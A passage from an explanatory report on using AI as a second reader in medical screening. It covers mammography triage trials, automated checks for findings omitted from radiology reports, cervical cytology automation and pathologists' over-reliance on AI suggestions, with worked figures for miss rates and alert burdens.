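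The detection result for sorting is less reassuring than it looks because, as Sossavi and colleagues explain, each sorting study chose its threshold to preserve the programme's past sensitivity. A ratio near 1 is therefore partly built in. Even so, in a Swedish simulation with tomosynthesis, leaving about half of the examinations unread missed 6 of 127 cancers. Most of the 13 studies in the review were simulations on old images, and six had no follow-up for interval cancers.

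A second review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study of single reading, and found a detection ratio of 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55). It advises against using that figure because the three studies addressed different questions. A service should look at the trial closest to its own plan instead of the pooled average.

### What programmes had decided by December 2026

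Sweden has moved furthest towards the MASAI arrangement. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. Denmark's programme also uses AI, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens while reading fell by 33.5%. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

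Recruitment has begun for EDITH, England's trial of AI in breast cancer screening, The Cancer Letter reported on 4 December in *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will read every mammogram in the trial, and the health service will change its practice only if reading with AI proves as safe and effective as the current method, according to Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Ireland's health service was still only exploring the technology in October, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

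European advice is divided. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, takes MASAI as confirmation that AI-supported reading has a role in the future of screening. But the European Commission's panel suggests against single reading with AI support, which more than nine in ten women in a MASAI-style programme would get.

For a service that needs to save reading time now, the best evidence supports MASAI's rules, under which at least one person reads every mammogram. The evidence for removing the last reader is much weaker, because it comes from simulations and provides little information about cancers that people also miss.

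### Check the low-scoring group

Having two radiologists read a random sample of low-scoring examinations does not work well as a safeguard, because cancers are too rare among them. In PRAIM, radiologists found about 17 cancers per 100,000 examinations tagged as normal, so a service would have to double-read about 6,000 of them to expect to find one.

Cancer registries provide more information for less work. The service can store the AI's score for every woman, ideally starting a year or more before it begins sorting examinations by score, and later look up the scores of women who developed interval or next-round cancers. It should then compare the rate of these cancers among low-scoring women before and after sorting began. If the rate rises, the removal of a reader is a likely cause, but a software update or new scanners could also be responsible.

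At MASAI's rate, a service that screens 50,000 women would have about 78 interval cancers to examine. That is enough to reveal a large problem but not a small one, so services that use the same software and threshold should pool their results. Radiologists should also review the mammograms of low-scoring cancers, mixed with normal mammograms. If they can see many of the cancers, the service should lower the score at which a second person reads the examination.

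## Add a check for findings outside the question

Sorting changes how many people search a mammogram for breast cancer, but not what they search for. In the earlier chest CT example, 100 of 1,000 important findings lay outside the question about nodules, and the radiologist missed 60 of them. A second or third nodule detector would leave all 60 unreported, because it has no output for findings other than nodules, such as those in the aorta. A reader who looked for other findings and caught half of the 60 would lower the floor on missed findings from 6% of all important findings to 3%.

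A hospital can add such a reader in four ways, and can combine them:

| Design | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended AI pass over the same image | Can mention anything | Many false alarms, and no fixed list to test it against |
| Detector with many outputs | A score for every finding on its list, whatever the request | No output for anything off the list |
| Comparison of the finished report with an AI reading | Alerts only for findings that the report leaves out | Same blind spots as the AI, and errors in interpreting vague reports |
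| Human reader assigned the rest of the image | Clinical judgement and knowledge of earlier scans | Costs a radiologist's time |

For a chest CT, the human reader would skip the lungs and report on the aorta, heart, breasts, bones and upper abdomen. Some teaching hospitals already do something similar. Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, describe a Seattle emergency department where trainees working overnight often check quickly for acute problems, and a senior radiologist later reviews the images and expands the report. They collected 255 changes that senior radiologists had made to reports on 50 abdominal CTs, some from daytime shifts, and 171 of the changes were additions. A radiologist rated 19 of the 255 changes critical and 184 negligible, so most of what a wider look finds doesn't matter.

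### A second model that looks for omissions

Shin tested the open-ended design on 24 scan descriptions. GPT-4o mini wrote a work-up of the nodule in each and never mentioned the dangerous finding. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each description and work-up and asked it to flag any critical finding the work-up had left out. It flagged the missing finding in all 24.

A critic that objected to every report would get the same score, so Shin also tested the actual critic on 24 descriptions with nothing dangerous in them. It raised a false alert in three (12%). In one, it disputed the category and follow-up for the nodule, and in the other two it pointed out that the report hadn't stated that something was absent or unchanged. It didn't invent an emergency in any of them. A stricter instruction might prevent alerts like these. With so few cases, the actual false-alert rate could be anywhere from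 about 4% to 31%.

The critic received a written description that already included the dangerous finding, so it only had to compare two texts. The experiment did not test whether a model can detect a widened aorta on a scan.

A hospital that controls the prompt can try widening it first. A hospital that can't change the prompt, or that wants a separate check, can add a critic.

### Checking a report against the image is harder

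Sun and colleagues gave general-purpose models an abdominal CT, the preliminary report and one proposed change, and asked whether the images supported the change. The test had 153 real changes and 121 plausible but false ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right 69% of the time. Answering "agree" every time would have scored 48%. Finding an omission is harder because nobody tells the model where to look. Newer models may do better, but a hospital should test them on its own scans before relying on them.

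A model that writes a complete report could also serve as the open-ended reader. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 such models for CT and 10 for chest X-rays with a template report that describes a normal scan and is the same for every image. Several X-ray models beat the template, but most CT models made more clinically significant errors than it did, because their unsupported findings outnumbered the real findings they reported correctly. If a hospital removed the findings its radiologists had already reported, an even larger share of the rest would be false.

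That comparison may be too harsh, because it treats anything missing from the radiologist's report as absent from the scan. A model that spotted a widened aorta the radiologist had left out would lose points for it. To judge how well a model works as a safety check, someone has to look at the images behind its "unsupported" findings.

A report generator can also leave out something it has detected. *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) shows a scan where the researchers could recover all four labelled findings from a model's internal image features, but the model's report mentioned none of them. Another version, which had to decide on each finding before writing, reported all four. The researchers chose this scan to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It is still a reason to ask software for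 a yes or no on each dangerous finding instead of relying on its written report.

### 25,104 chest X-rays and their signed reports

The main field test of report checking comes from Laurens Topff and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*. They ran software from the company Oxipit on old X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The process had five steps:

1. A neural network scored each X-ray for a list of findings and highlighted where they were.
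2. A separate program extracted the findings from the radiologist's signed report.
3. The software compared the two and raised an alert if the report didn't mention something the network had detected.
4. A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed every alert and passed on those that could affect the patient's care.
5. A radiologist at the hospital confirmed or rejected them.

| Stage | X-rays |
|---|---|
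| Checked by the software | 25,104 |
| Alerts | 5,289 (21.1%) |
| Passed on by Oxipit's radiologist | 47 |
| Confirmed by the hospital | 35 (0.14%) |

The 35 confirmed misses were 25 lung nodules, six small pockets of air around the lung and four areas of consolidation. One patient was a 63-year-old woman with ovarian cancer. The radiologist had reported her X-ray as normal, but the software marked a nodule that was a metastasis.

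People reviewed 151 alerts for each confirmed miss, but this took only roughly eight minutes because Oxipit's radiologist spent about three seconds on each alert. The whole review took under five hours. The radiologist had no earlier X-rays to compare, and nobody else checked the 5,242 dismissed alerts. The 0.14% rate therefore includes only the misses this process caught, and the true rate is probably higher.

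Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs*, suggest how much higher it could be. Two chest radiologists re-read 2,407 X-rays with normal reports and found something unreported in 342 (14%). They counted findings of any importance, which explains part of the gap, but rated most as at least borderline important. An AI from another company, Qure.ai, caught 69 of 131 missed findings. It was among its least accurate at detecting air around the lung and a widened mediastinum, the possible sign of a widened aorta.

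The Dutch system would not have flagged a widened aorta. It could raise alerts for only seven findings: nodules or masses, consolidation, air around the lung, air in the mediastinum, air in the abdomen, rib fractures and misplaced devices. Nearly all the alerts were for the first three. The check covered more than a typical request does, but it still left out many findings.

Vague wording in reports caused some of the false alerts. In a sample of 529 reports that the software had flagged, 94 used phrases such as "known extensive disease", which it couldn't match to a specific finding. The software also couldn't catch a nodule that the radiologist had described but wrongly called harmless, because the report mentioned it.

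### More recent checks in hospitals

*Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes adding an AI reader called LiON to routine CT reading for 10,333 patients in China. With its help, doctors found 51 liver lesions they had overlooked, 15 of them malignant, and amended 37 reports. When the AI and the first doctor disagreed, a senior radiologist reviewed the case and could take it to a team of specialists, according to 赵 (2026), in *两个月发现15例漏诊，达摩院肝癌AI模型登上顶刊*. For one 65-year-old patient with normal blood tests and a history of bladder cancer, the first doctor had reported only a calcified spot in the liver, but the AI identified a metastasis.

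Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) notes that a tumour elsewhere in the body can draw the doctor's attention away from small liver metastases. A reader that examines only the liver can help find them but will miss everything outside the liver. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better. The hospital plans a randomised trial that will count missed malignant lesions, according to Tundra Space's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT*.

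Narrow checks can produce very few false alerts. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes software that drafts reports and also screened 97,651 studies for unexpected air around the lung. It flagged 78 studies with clinically significant cases in real time, with 72.7% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Topff and colleagues cite a similar result for unreported lung nodules on emergency CT. The software flagged only 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists amended the reports for 34 of them.

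AI drafts may also reduce errors. Yesil (2026), in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, reports that clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% on CT and 31% on chest X-rays when radiologists used drafts from the company Aidoc. These figures don't separate omissions from other errors. A draft is a poor safety check because a radiologist who starts from it may accept its omissions. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), reviewers found an omission in 12.7% of AI reports and 8.0% of radiologists' reports.

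Some products that check reports don't analyze the image. The system in *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) flagged 14.1% of 638 reports, mostly because sections of the report didn't match. This proofreading is useful, but it can't detect a widened aorta that nobody wrote down. Buyers should ask whether a report checker also analyzes the image.

### How many alerts for each catch

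The number of alerts that people must review for each true catch depends on three rates. Let *p* be the share of reports that leave out an important finding, *s* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of other reports that it wrongly flags. Then

alerts per catch = 1 + *f* × (1 − *p*) / (*s* × *p*)

The table uses the results for Shin's critic, which caught every omission and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the other reports.

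| Per 10,000 reports | 1% have an omission | 0.1% have an omission |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 100 | 10 |
| False alerts | 1,238 | 1,249 |
| Alerts per catch | 13 | 126 |
| Alerts per catch if the check finds only half the omissions | 26 | 251 |
| Alerts per catch if it wrongly flags only 1% | 2 | 11 |

The check's yield depends on how often reports omit the finding, not on how often patients have it. If 1% of patients have a widened aorta and radiologists report nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of all reports omit one. The fewer findings radiologists omit, the more alerts someone must review to catch each omission.

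The Dutch figure of 151 alerts per catch is close to the 126 in the table. Reviewing 126 alerts at three seconds each takes about six minutes. For a CT alert, someone may need to scroll through the scan, and at two minutes each, 126 alerts would take more than four hours.

Running the check again on its own alerts can help. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a three-pass check for text errors cut the number of reports needing human review from 192 to 88 per 1,000, while catching about as many real errors. It is unclear whether this works as well for images, since a model that mistakes a normal aorta for a widened one may do so every time.

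Adding a separate detector for each finding makes the problem worse. Twenty detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of normal scans would together flag about 18% if their errors were independent. *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a radiologist reading one chest CT with three AI tools that each define "urgent" differently and deliver results at different points in the reading. A single list with one set of rules would be easier to manage.

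### Limit the check to findings that change care

A correct alert can still harm a patient through overdiagnosis, which means finding a real abnormality that would never have caused trouble. Overdiagnosis can lead to more scans, a biopsy or years of worry, but the alert calculation counts such a finding as a catch. In the LiON trial, 36 of the 51 overlooked lesions were not malignant. Some may still have needed attention, but others may have led only to extra tests.

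An AI may also be better at finding harmless abnormalities than important ones. In Kaviani and colleagues' study, the area under the ROC curve was 0.71 for missed nodules that were calcified and unimportant, but 0.55, barely better than guessing, for the nodules that mattered.

The best protection is a short list of findings that would change what a doctor does. Corbière and colleagues sort findings into four levels, adapted from guidance by the American College of Radiology:

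- **Critical:** immediately life-threatening, such as air trapped under pressure in the chest.
- **Urgent:** less immediate, but still needing prompt action.
- **Notable:** needing follow-up or further tests, such as a 7 mm gallbladder polyp.
- **Routine:** needing no action, such as a finding too small to follow up.

A hospital could start with the critical and urgent findings and add a notable one only if it has a clear follow-up plan and an acceptable false-alert rate. For a widened aorta, the check might send an alert only if the diameter is above a set limit and neither the current report nor any previous one mentions the widening. Checking earlier reports matters because three of the 12 alerts that the Dutch hospitals rejected were for known findings that hadn't changed.

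The hospital's own doctors should choose what goes on the list, since opinions differ about how important a finding is. Corbière and colleagues planted errors in reports and meant all of them to be clinically significant, but the radiologists who reviewed the reports rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant.

### Decide who acts on an alert

An alert about the aorta can easily become nobody's responsibility. The doctor ordered the scan to check a nodule, the radiologist has already signed the report, and the software's maker can say that a clinician makes the final decision. The hospital needs to decide who is responsible for such alerts before it switches the check on.

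The radiologist who signed the report should normally review the alert and amend the report, with a named colleague covering off-duty hours. The amended report should name who will follow up the finding, because a lung specialist may not be the right person to manage an aortic finding. For critical findings, someone should also phone the treating doctor and record that the message arrived. *Radiology-to-Surgical Consultation Timing for Suspected Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* cites evidence that automatically tracking critical results until someone acknowledges them improves speed and record-keeping.

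More dangerous findings should be reviewed sooner. A daily review is soon enough for a small nodule but too late for air trapped under pressure in the chest. Missed findings are easiest to act on while the first reader is still involved. *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Detection of Colonic Angiodysplasia Can Improve Endoscopic Reporting Consistency* proposes a system that saves images of abnormal blood vessels during a colonoscopy, checks the examiner's report and, if the report doesn't mention the vessels, shows the examiner the images.

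A hospital should not generate more alerts than its staff can review. An unread alert doesn't help the patient, and it leaves a record that the hospital had a warning and did nothing. Legal duties vary between countries, so the hospital should get advice on how long to keep alerts and who must answer them.

Before putting the check into routine use, the hospital can run it on several months of old reports to count the alerts and time the reviews. This won't show which findings the check misses, and a random sample of scans without alerts would contain too few omissions to help much. The hospital can measure how many omissions the check catches by adding scans with confirmed widened aortas and removing any mention of the aorta from their reports. The check should pass this test using the images themselves rather than written descriptions of them.

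## Apply the same checks to pathology and cytology slides

A hospital can confirm a widened aorta by measuring it, and a biopsy usually shows whether a mark on a mammogram was cancer. Pathology often has no outside check, because pathologists are the people who read the biopsies. If a pathologist and an AI reader both overlook a cancer on a slide, the slide will be recorded as benign. A study that uses a pathologist's diagnosis as the truth will count both readers as correct.

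### Tissue that neither reader sees

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue. Cytologists examine loose cells, such as those collected from the cervix. A biopsy needle can miss a tumour, and the laboratory cuts only a few slices from each tissue sample. A second reader of the same slide can't see a tumour that the needle missed or that lies in the uncut tissue.

Scanning a slide can also leave out some tissue. *Potential quality pitfalls of digitalized whole slide image of breast pathology* explains that scanners first take a low-resolution picture and then magnify only the areas where they detect tissue. The scans in that study missed some fatty tissue. None of it contained a breast lesion, but the paper warns about tumours that arise in fat. An AI and a pathologist who both work from the scan would not see the missing tissue, so an auditor should compare some scans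 with the glass slides.

A slide holds more than anyone can view at once. One scanned cervical slide has over six billion pixels and 5,000 to 100,000 cells, according to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*. Pathologists look over a slide at low magnification and zoom in on what seems suspicious, which puts the rest out of view. They can miss something because they never looked at it closely, as radiologists can with a CT scan that has hundreds of slices.

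*Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise* tracked the eyes of seven pathologists reading breast biopsies. The less expert pathologists were more likely to look at and return to areas that stood out but had no diagnostic value. Returning to these areas did little to predict a wrong diagnosis, so the errors may have had more to do with interpretation.

The experiments on satisfaction of search described earlier used radiologists, students and members of the public, so they don't show how strong the effect is in pathologists. Prostate biopsies would suit a test because they come as several separate strips of tissue. An auditor could show pathologists two versions of a case, with the same faint cancer beside a benign strip in one and beside an obvious cancer in the other.

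### Second review mostly covers known cancers

Cancer centres often re-read a patient's slides before starting treatment. *Impact of review of histopathology specimens at a tertiary oncology hospital* found major discrepancies in 17% of 700 cases at a hospital in eastern India, and cites rates of 6.3% and 2.2% at two American centres. *Histopathological Diagnostic Discrepancies in Soft Tissue Tumours Referred to a Specialist Centre* found major discrepancies in 10.9% of 349 specimens. *Relevance of minor discrepancies at second pathology review in gynaecological cancer* cites studies in which 0.6% to 13.5% of cases had a discrepancy that changed treatment.

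These rates vary with the type of tumour, the quality of the first laboratory and the definition of "major". They are also a poor measure of missed cancers, because a patient whose cancer the first pathologist called benign usually goes home, and no cancer centre asks for the slides. In the soft tissue study, the largest group of major discrepancies (15 of 38) was cases where one cancer was mistaken for another.

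Routine checks can have the same gap. *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* describes a department where a second pathologist must review every high-grade diagnosis by a routine pathologist. That catches false alarms, but nobody rechecks a high-grade lesion that the first pathologist called normal. *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies in the Pathology Departments*, an audit of two pathology departments in England, included only cases that staff had discussed at discrepancy meetings, so it missed errors that nobody had noticed. To find missed cancers, a department has to have a second pathologist re-read a random sample of slides reported as benign, without seeing the first diagnosis.

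### A machine that chooses where people look

For over 20 years, cervical screening has used machines to direct human attention. In manual reading, a cytoscreener (a technician trained to spot abnormal cells) searches the whole slide. With a location-guided system, software scans the slide first and picks a few fields of view, the areas visible through the microscope at one time. The cytoscreener examines those and searches the rest of the slide only if something in them looks abnormal.

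*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) was a randomised trial of two such systems in Manchester. The ThinPrep Imaging System shows 22 fields of view and the FocalPoint system 10. Staff read 48,271 samples both manually and with one of the systems, and the worse result determined the woman's care. The main outcome was detection of CIN2+, meaning moderate or severe precancerous changes or cancer, which pathologists confirmed on tissue.

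Manual reading found 660 of the 707 confirmed cases and automation-assisted reading found 608, giving assisted reading a relative sensitivity of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). Its gain in specificity was negligible. Although cytoscreeners read about 20 slides an hour with the machines, compared with nine without, Kitchener and colleagues recommended against adopting the machines.

The trial appears to show that the two methods complement each other well, since both missed only 16 cases. But 88% of the women with negative results went back to routine screening with no further examination, so nobody knows how many of them had CIN2+. Elsewhere in the paper, Kitchener and colleagues use an outside estimate that manual reading has a sensitivity of 79%. That estimate was for a slightly different threshold, but it allows a rough correction:

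| CIN2+ | As counted | If manual reading found 79% |
|---|---|---|
| Both found | 577 | 577 |
| Only manual reading found | 83 | 83 |
| Only automation-assisted reading found | 31 | 31 |
| Both missed | 16 | about 144 |
| Both missed, if independent | 7 | about 48 |
| Miss correlation | 0.15 | about 0.6 |

In the confirmed cases alone, the misses look almost independent. After the correction, their correlation is about as high as the upper estimates for radiologists and AI in breast screening.

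### Most of the missed cells were on display

Reviewers re-examined 61 cases of CIN2+ that manual reading had found and automation-assisted reading had missed. In 46 of them, the displayed fields contained abnormal cells, but the cytoscreener had not recognised them. In the other 15, the machine had not displayed the abnormal cells, and six of those were slides that FocalPoint had marked as needing no human review.

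The reviewers knew what they were looking for, so 46 may be too high. Even so, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a similar split in an early study of chest X-rays, where about 30% of errors came from readers never looking at the nodule. Better software for choosing fields would have prevented at most a quarter of these 61 misses.

The narrow view may have contributed to the rest. When reviewers re-examined 39 of the missed slides, they found the abnormal cells at the edge of the field in seven. In manual reading the fields overlap, so a cell at the edge of one appears nearer the middle of the next. Reviewers also thought that seeing only a few isolated fields made it harder to compare a cell with the rest of the slide. Cytoscreeners found the work more monotonous, which could have made them less vigilant. Inexperience with the machines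 is a less likely cause, because the disagreements were spread evenly over three years.

FocalPoint did better at sorting slides. It marked 22% of them as needing no further review, and those slides included 10 of 321 CIN2+ cases overall and 2 of 222 among women attending routine screening. This result is encouraging, but like the breast screening simulations, it counts only cases that somebody found.

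A Scottish evaluation that Kitchener and colleagues discuss was more favourable to the ThinPrep system. Researchers randomly assigned about 110,000 samples to manual or automated reading and found similar sensitivity (93.7% and 91.8%). However, they defined sensitivity as the share of abnormal results that the first reading caught before the laboratory's own checks, so an abnormality that the checks also missed did not count against either method. MAVARIC is the better guide because it used tissue diagnoses and paired readings.

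### Newer cytology systems

Newer systems show a gallery of individual cells. The Genius system, which the FDA authorised in 2024, displays 30 images per slide, with more on request. In the study that supported the authorisation, three teams at each of four laboratories read about 490 slides manually, then with the ThinPrep Imaging System, then with Genius. For high-grade lesions and cancers, sensitivity was 74.0% with manual reading, 77.9% with ThinPrep and 81.5% with Genius. Specificity fell from 97.2% with manual reading to 94.8% with Genius.

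The average hides large differences between laboratories:

| Laboratory | Sensitivity, manual | Sensitivity, Genius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 86.7% |

Without laboratory 3, the published counts give 80.1% for manual reading and 80.7% for Genius, so nearly all of the gain came from one laboratory that did poorly by hand. The laboratory that did best by hand did worse with Genius. Povyakalo and colleagues found a similar pattern with mammography software, which helped weaker readers with easier cancers and hindered the best readers with hard ones. In a randomised crossover trial of 1,920 women by Xue and colleagues, four cytopathologists with only one to three years of experience had a sensitivity of 85.7% with AI and 71.3% without it. A laboratory should therefore measure its own manual sensitivity before assuming that a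 system will help.

The Genius study also suggests that a manual reading could be a useful second check. In 858 readings of slides with high-grade lesions or cancer, the teams called 27 normal with Genius and 24 normal by hand, but only 2 normal both times. The study's main weakness is its reference standard, the majority opinion of three other teams that read the same slides. If all of them overlooked the abnormal cells, the slide counted as normal.

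In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women in China, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI called normal. Since most women screened have no abnormality, agreement could be this high even if the cytologists and the AI missed many of the same abnormalities.

Opinion on these systems has become more favourable since MAVARIC. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology* (Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues, 2024) summarises the evidence as showing that they perform as well as manual screening, though results are mixed between studies. The Institute of Biomedical Science (IBMS), a British professional body, wants the health service to start using AI-assisted cytology under controlled conditions with independent evaluation. MAVARIC's design would suit that evaluation if some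 women with two negative readings also had further tests.

### When the AI is wrong about a biopsy

Two studies of tissue slides report enough detail to separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* tested pathologists on liver cancers. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI. The last row comes from that paper's counts and covers the 39 slides with invasive cancer.

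| Correct diagnoses | No AI, all cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, hardest cases | 76% | 95% | 31% |
| Liver, other cases | 92% | 98% | 65% |
| Larynx, invasive cancer | 83% | 94% | 60% |

The right-hand column makes the AI look more harmful than it was, because slides that mislead software are often hard for people too. In the larynx study, the AI missed the cancer on six slides, and pathologists using it missed the same cancers in 19 of 48 readings. The pathologist had found the cancer without AI in only five of those 19. Overall, the AI reduced missed cancers from about 54 to 35 in 312 readings.

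Those five lost diagnoses may have been preventable. The AI had given all six slides a low confidence score, which the pathologists could see, but the less experienced ones still accepted its predictions of harmless or only mildly abnormal tissue. A department could first check how many correct predictions also get a low score, then either hide low-confidence predictions or send those slides to a second pathologist.

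Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured influence on a sliding scale. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on display. The usual measure of influence in such experiments is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

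If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist then settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5, because the pathologist moved halfway toward it. In a related statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's own. Pathologists abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. These reversals were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

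The AI improved estimates on average, so much of this influence was useful. The study design may also exaggerate the influence. Someone whose first estimate was too low by chance will tend to give a higher one two weeks later, which looks like following the AI if the AI's estimate was higher. A group that gave both estimates without AI would show how much of the shift was due to chance.

An earlier experiment on the same kind of task, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), found that pathologists followed the AI more closely when its estimate was near their own. This is a concern for second reading because an AI that shares a pathologist's error will seem to confirm it. The tendency to follow closer estimates weakened under time pressure, when pathologists relied on the AI more in general.

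### Prostate biopsies and tumours outside the question

Research on AI for prostate biopsies often measures only how well the software performs alone. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, from July 2026, compared an AI with the consensus of 11 pathologists, using specialists' diagnoses as the reference. The AI was highly sensitive to cancer, but no pathologist read the slides with its help. The paper acknowledges that its results can't show whether the AI would make pathologists more accurate or how they would respond to its errors.

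*Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, a review, cites conflicting evidence on that response. In one study, pathologists found even the AI's false alarms useful because they pointed to areas worth an extra stain. In another study, which was small, pathologists trusted the AI whether or not it was right.

These tools are also designed for narrow tasks. The prostate AI detects and grades adenocarcinoma, the usual prostate cancer, but isn't designed to detect a lymphoma in the same biopsy. An AI that searches lymph nodes for spread from breast cancer could find none in a node that contains a lymphoma, and a busy pathologist might read that result as "normal". The larynx software chooses between four diagnoses, from normal lining to invasive cancer of that lining, and the test slides contained nothing else. None of these experiments measured whether the AI made pathologists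 more likely to overlook a different tumour.

In MAVARIC, one of the cancers that manual reading caught and automation-assisted reading missed was an adenocarcinoma from outside the cervix. A search for cervical changes might miss this kind of cancer, though one case can't establish a rate. Developers can design systems to show findings beyond the main target, as Genius does by reserving one of its five rows of images for infectious organisms.

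A department can test this with the narrow-versus-open method from the chest CT example. The department mixes slides that contain an unexpected tumour, some with the target cancer and some without, into ordinary cases. One group of pathologists then reads all the slides with the AI, and another group reads them without it.

### Find a reference outside the slide

Most of the paired-error audit carries over to pathology, where a new stain or slide scanner is a reason to repeat it.

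If the software selects what the reader sees, the laboratory should store those selections. An auditor can then tell, as MAVARIC's reviewers did, whether the software failed to show the abnormal cells or the reader failed to recognise them.

The auditor should also check who labelled the AI's training data. In the cervical biopsy study, the senior pathologist who read the slides had earlier supplied training labels for the software, so any agreement between the two could partly reflect that pathologist's habits. The people who set the reference diagnosis should have had no part in training the AI or in the readings under test.

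The hardest step is confirming the cases that both readers called benign. The right reference depends on where the cancer might be:

| Where the cancer might be | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| On the slide, but nobody recognised it | Extra stains, a molecular test or a fresh expert reading |
| In the stored tissue, but not on the slide | Deeper sections |
| In the patient, but not in the sample | A repeat biopsy or later surgery |
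| Any of these | Follow-up through a cancer registry |

Only the first row describes a reading error, so an auditor who finds a cancer through follow-up should re-examine the original slide before blaming either reader. Extra stains also need a pathologist to interpret them, so they are less independent than a molecular test.

Testing every case that both readers called benign would cost too much, but a random sample can reveal a large problem. If 1% of these cases contain cancer, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one cancer. Finding none therefore suggests that the rate is below about 1%, as long as the reference test would have detected any cancers in the sample.

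In cervical screening, a cheaper option is to test the same sample for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. The test doesn't depend on anyone recognising an abnormal cell. An auditor can run it on samples classed as normal in both readings and offer further examination to the women who test positive. Programmes that test for HPV first, like the Dutch one that Olthof and colleagues modelled, read slides only from women who have the virus. They can follow up the women with normal slides and count how many have CIN2+.
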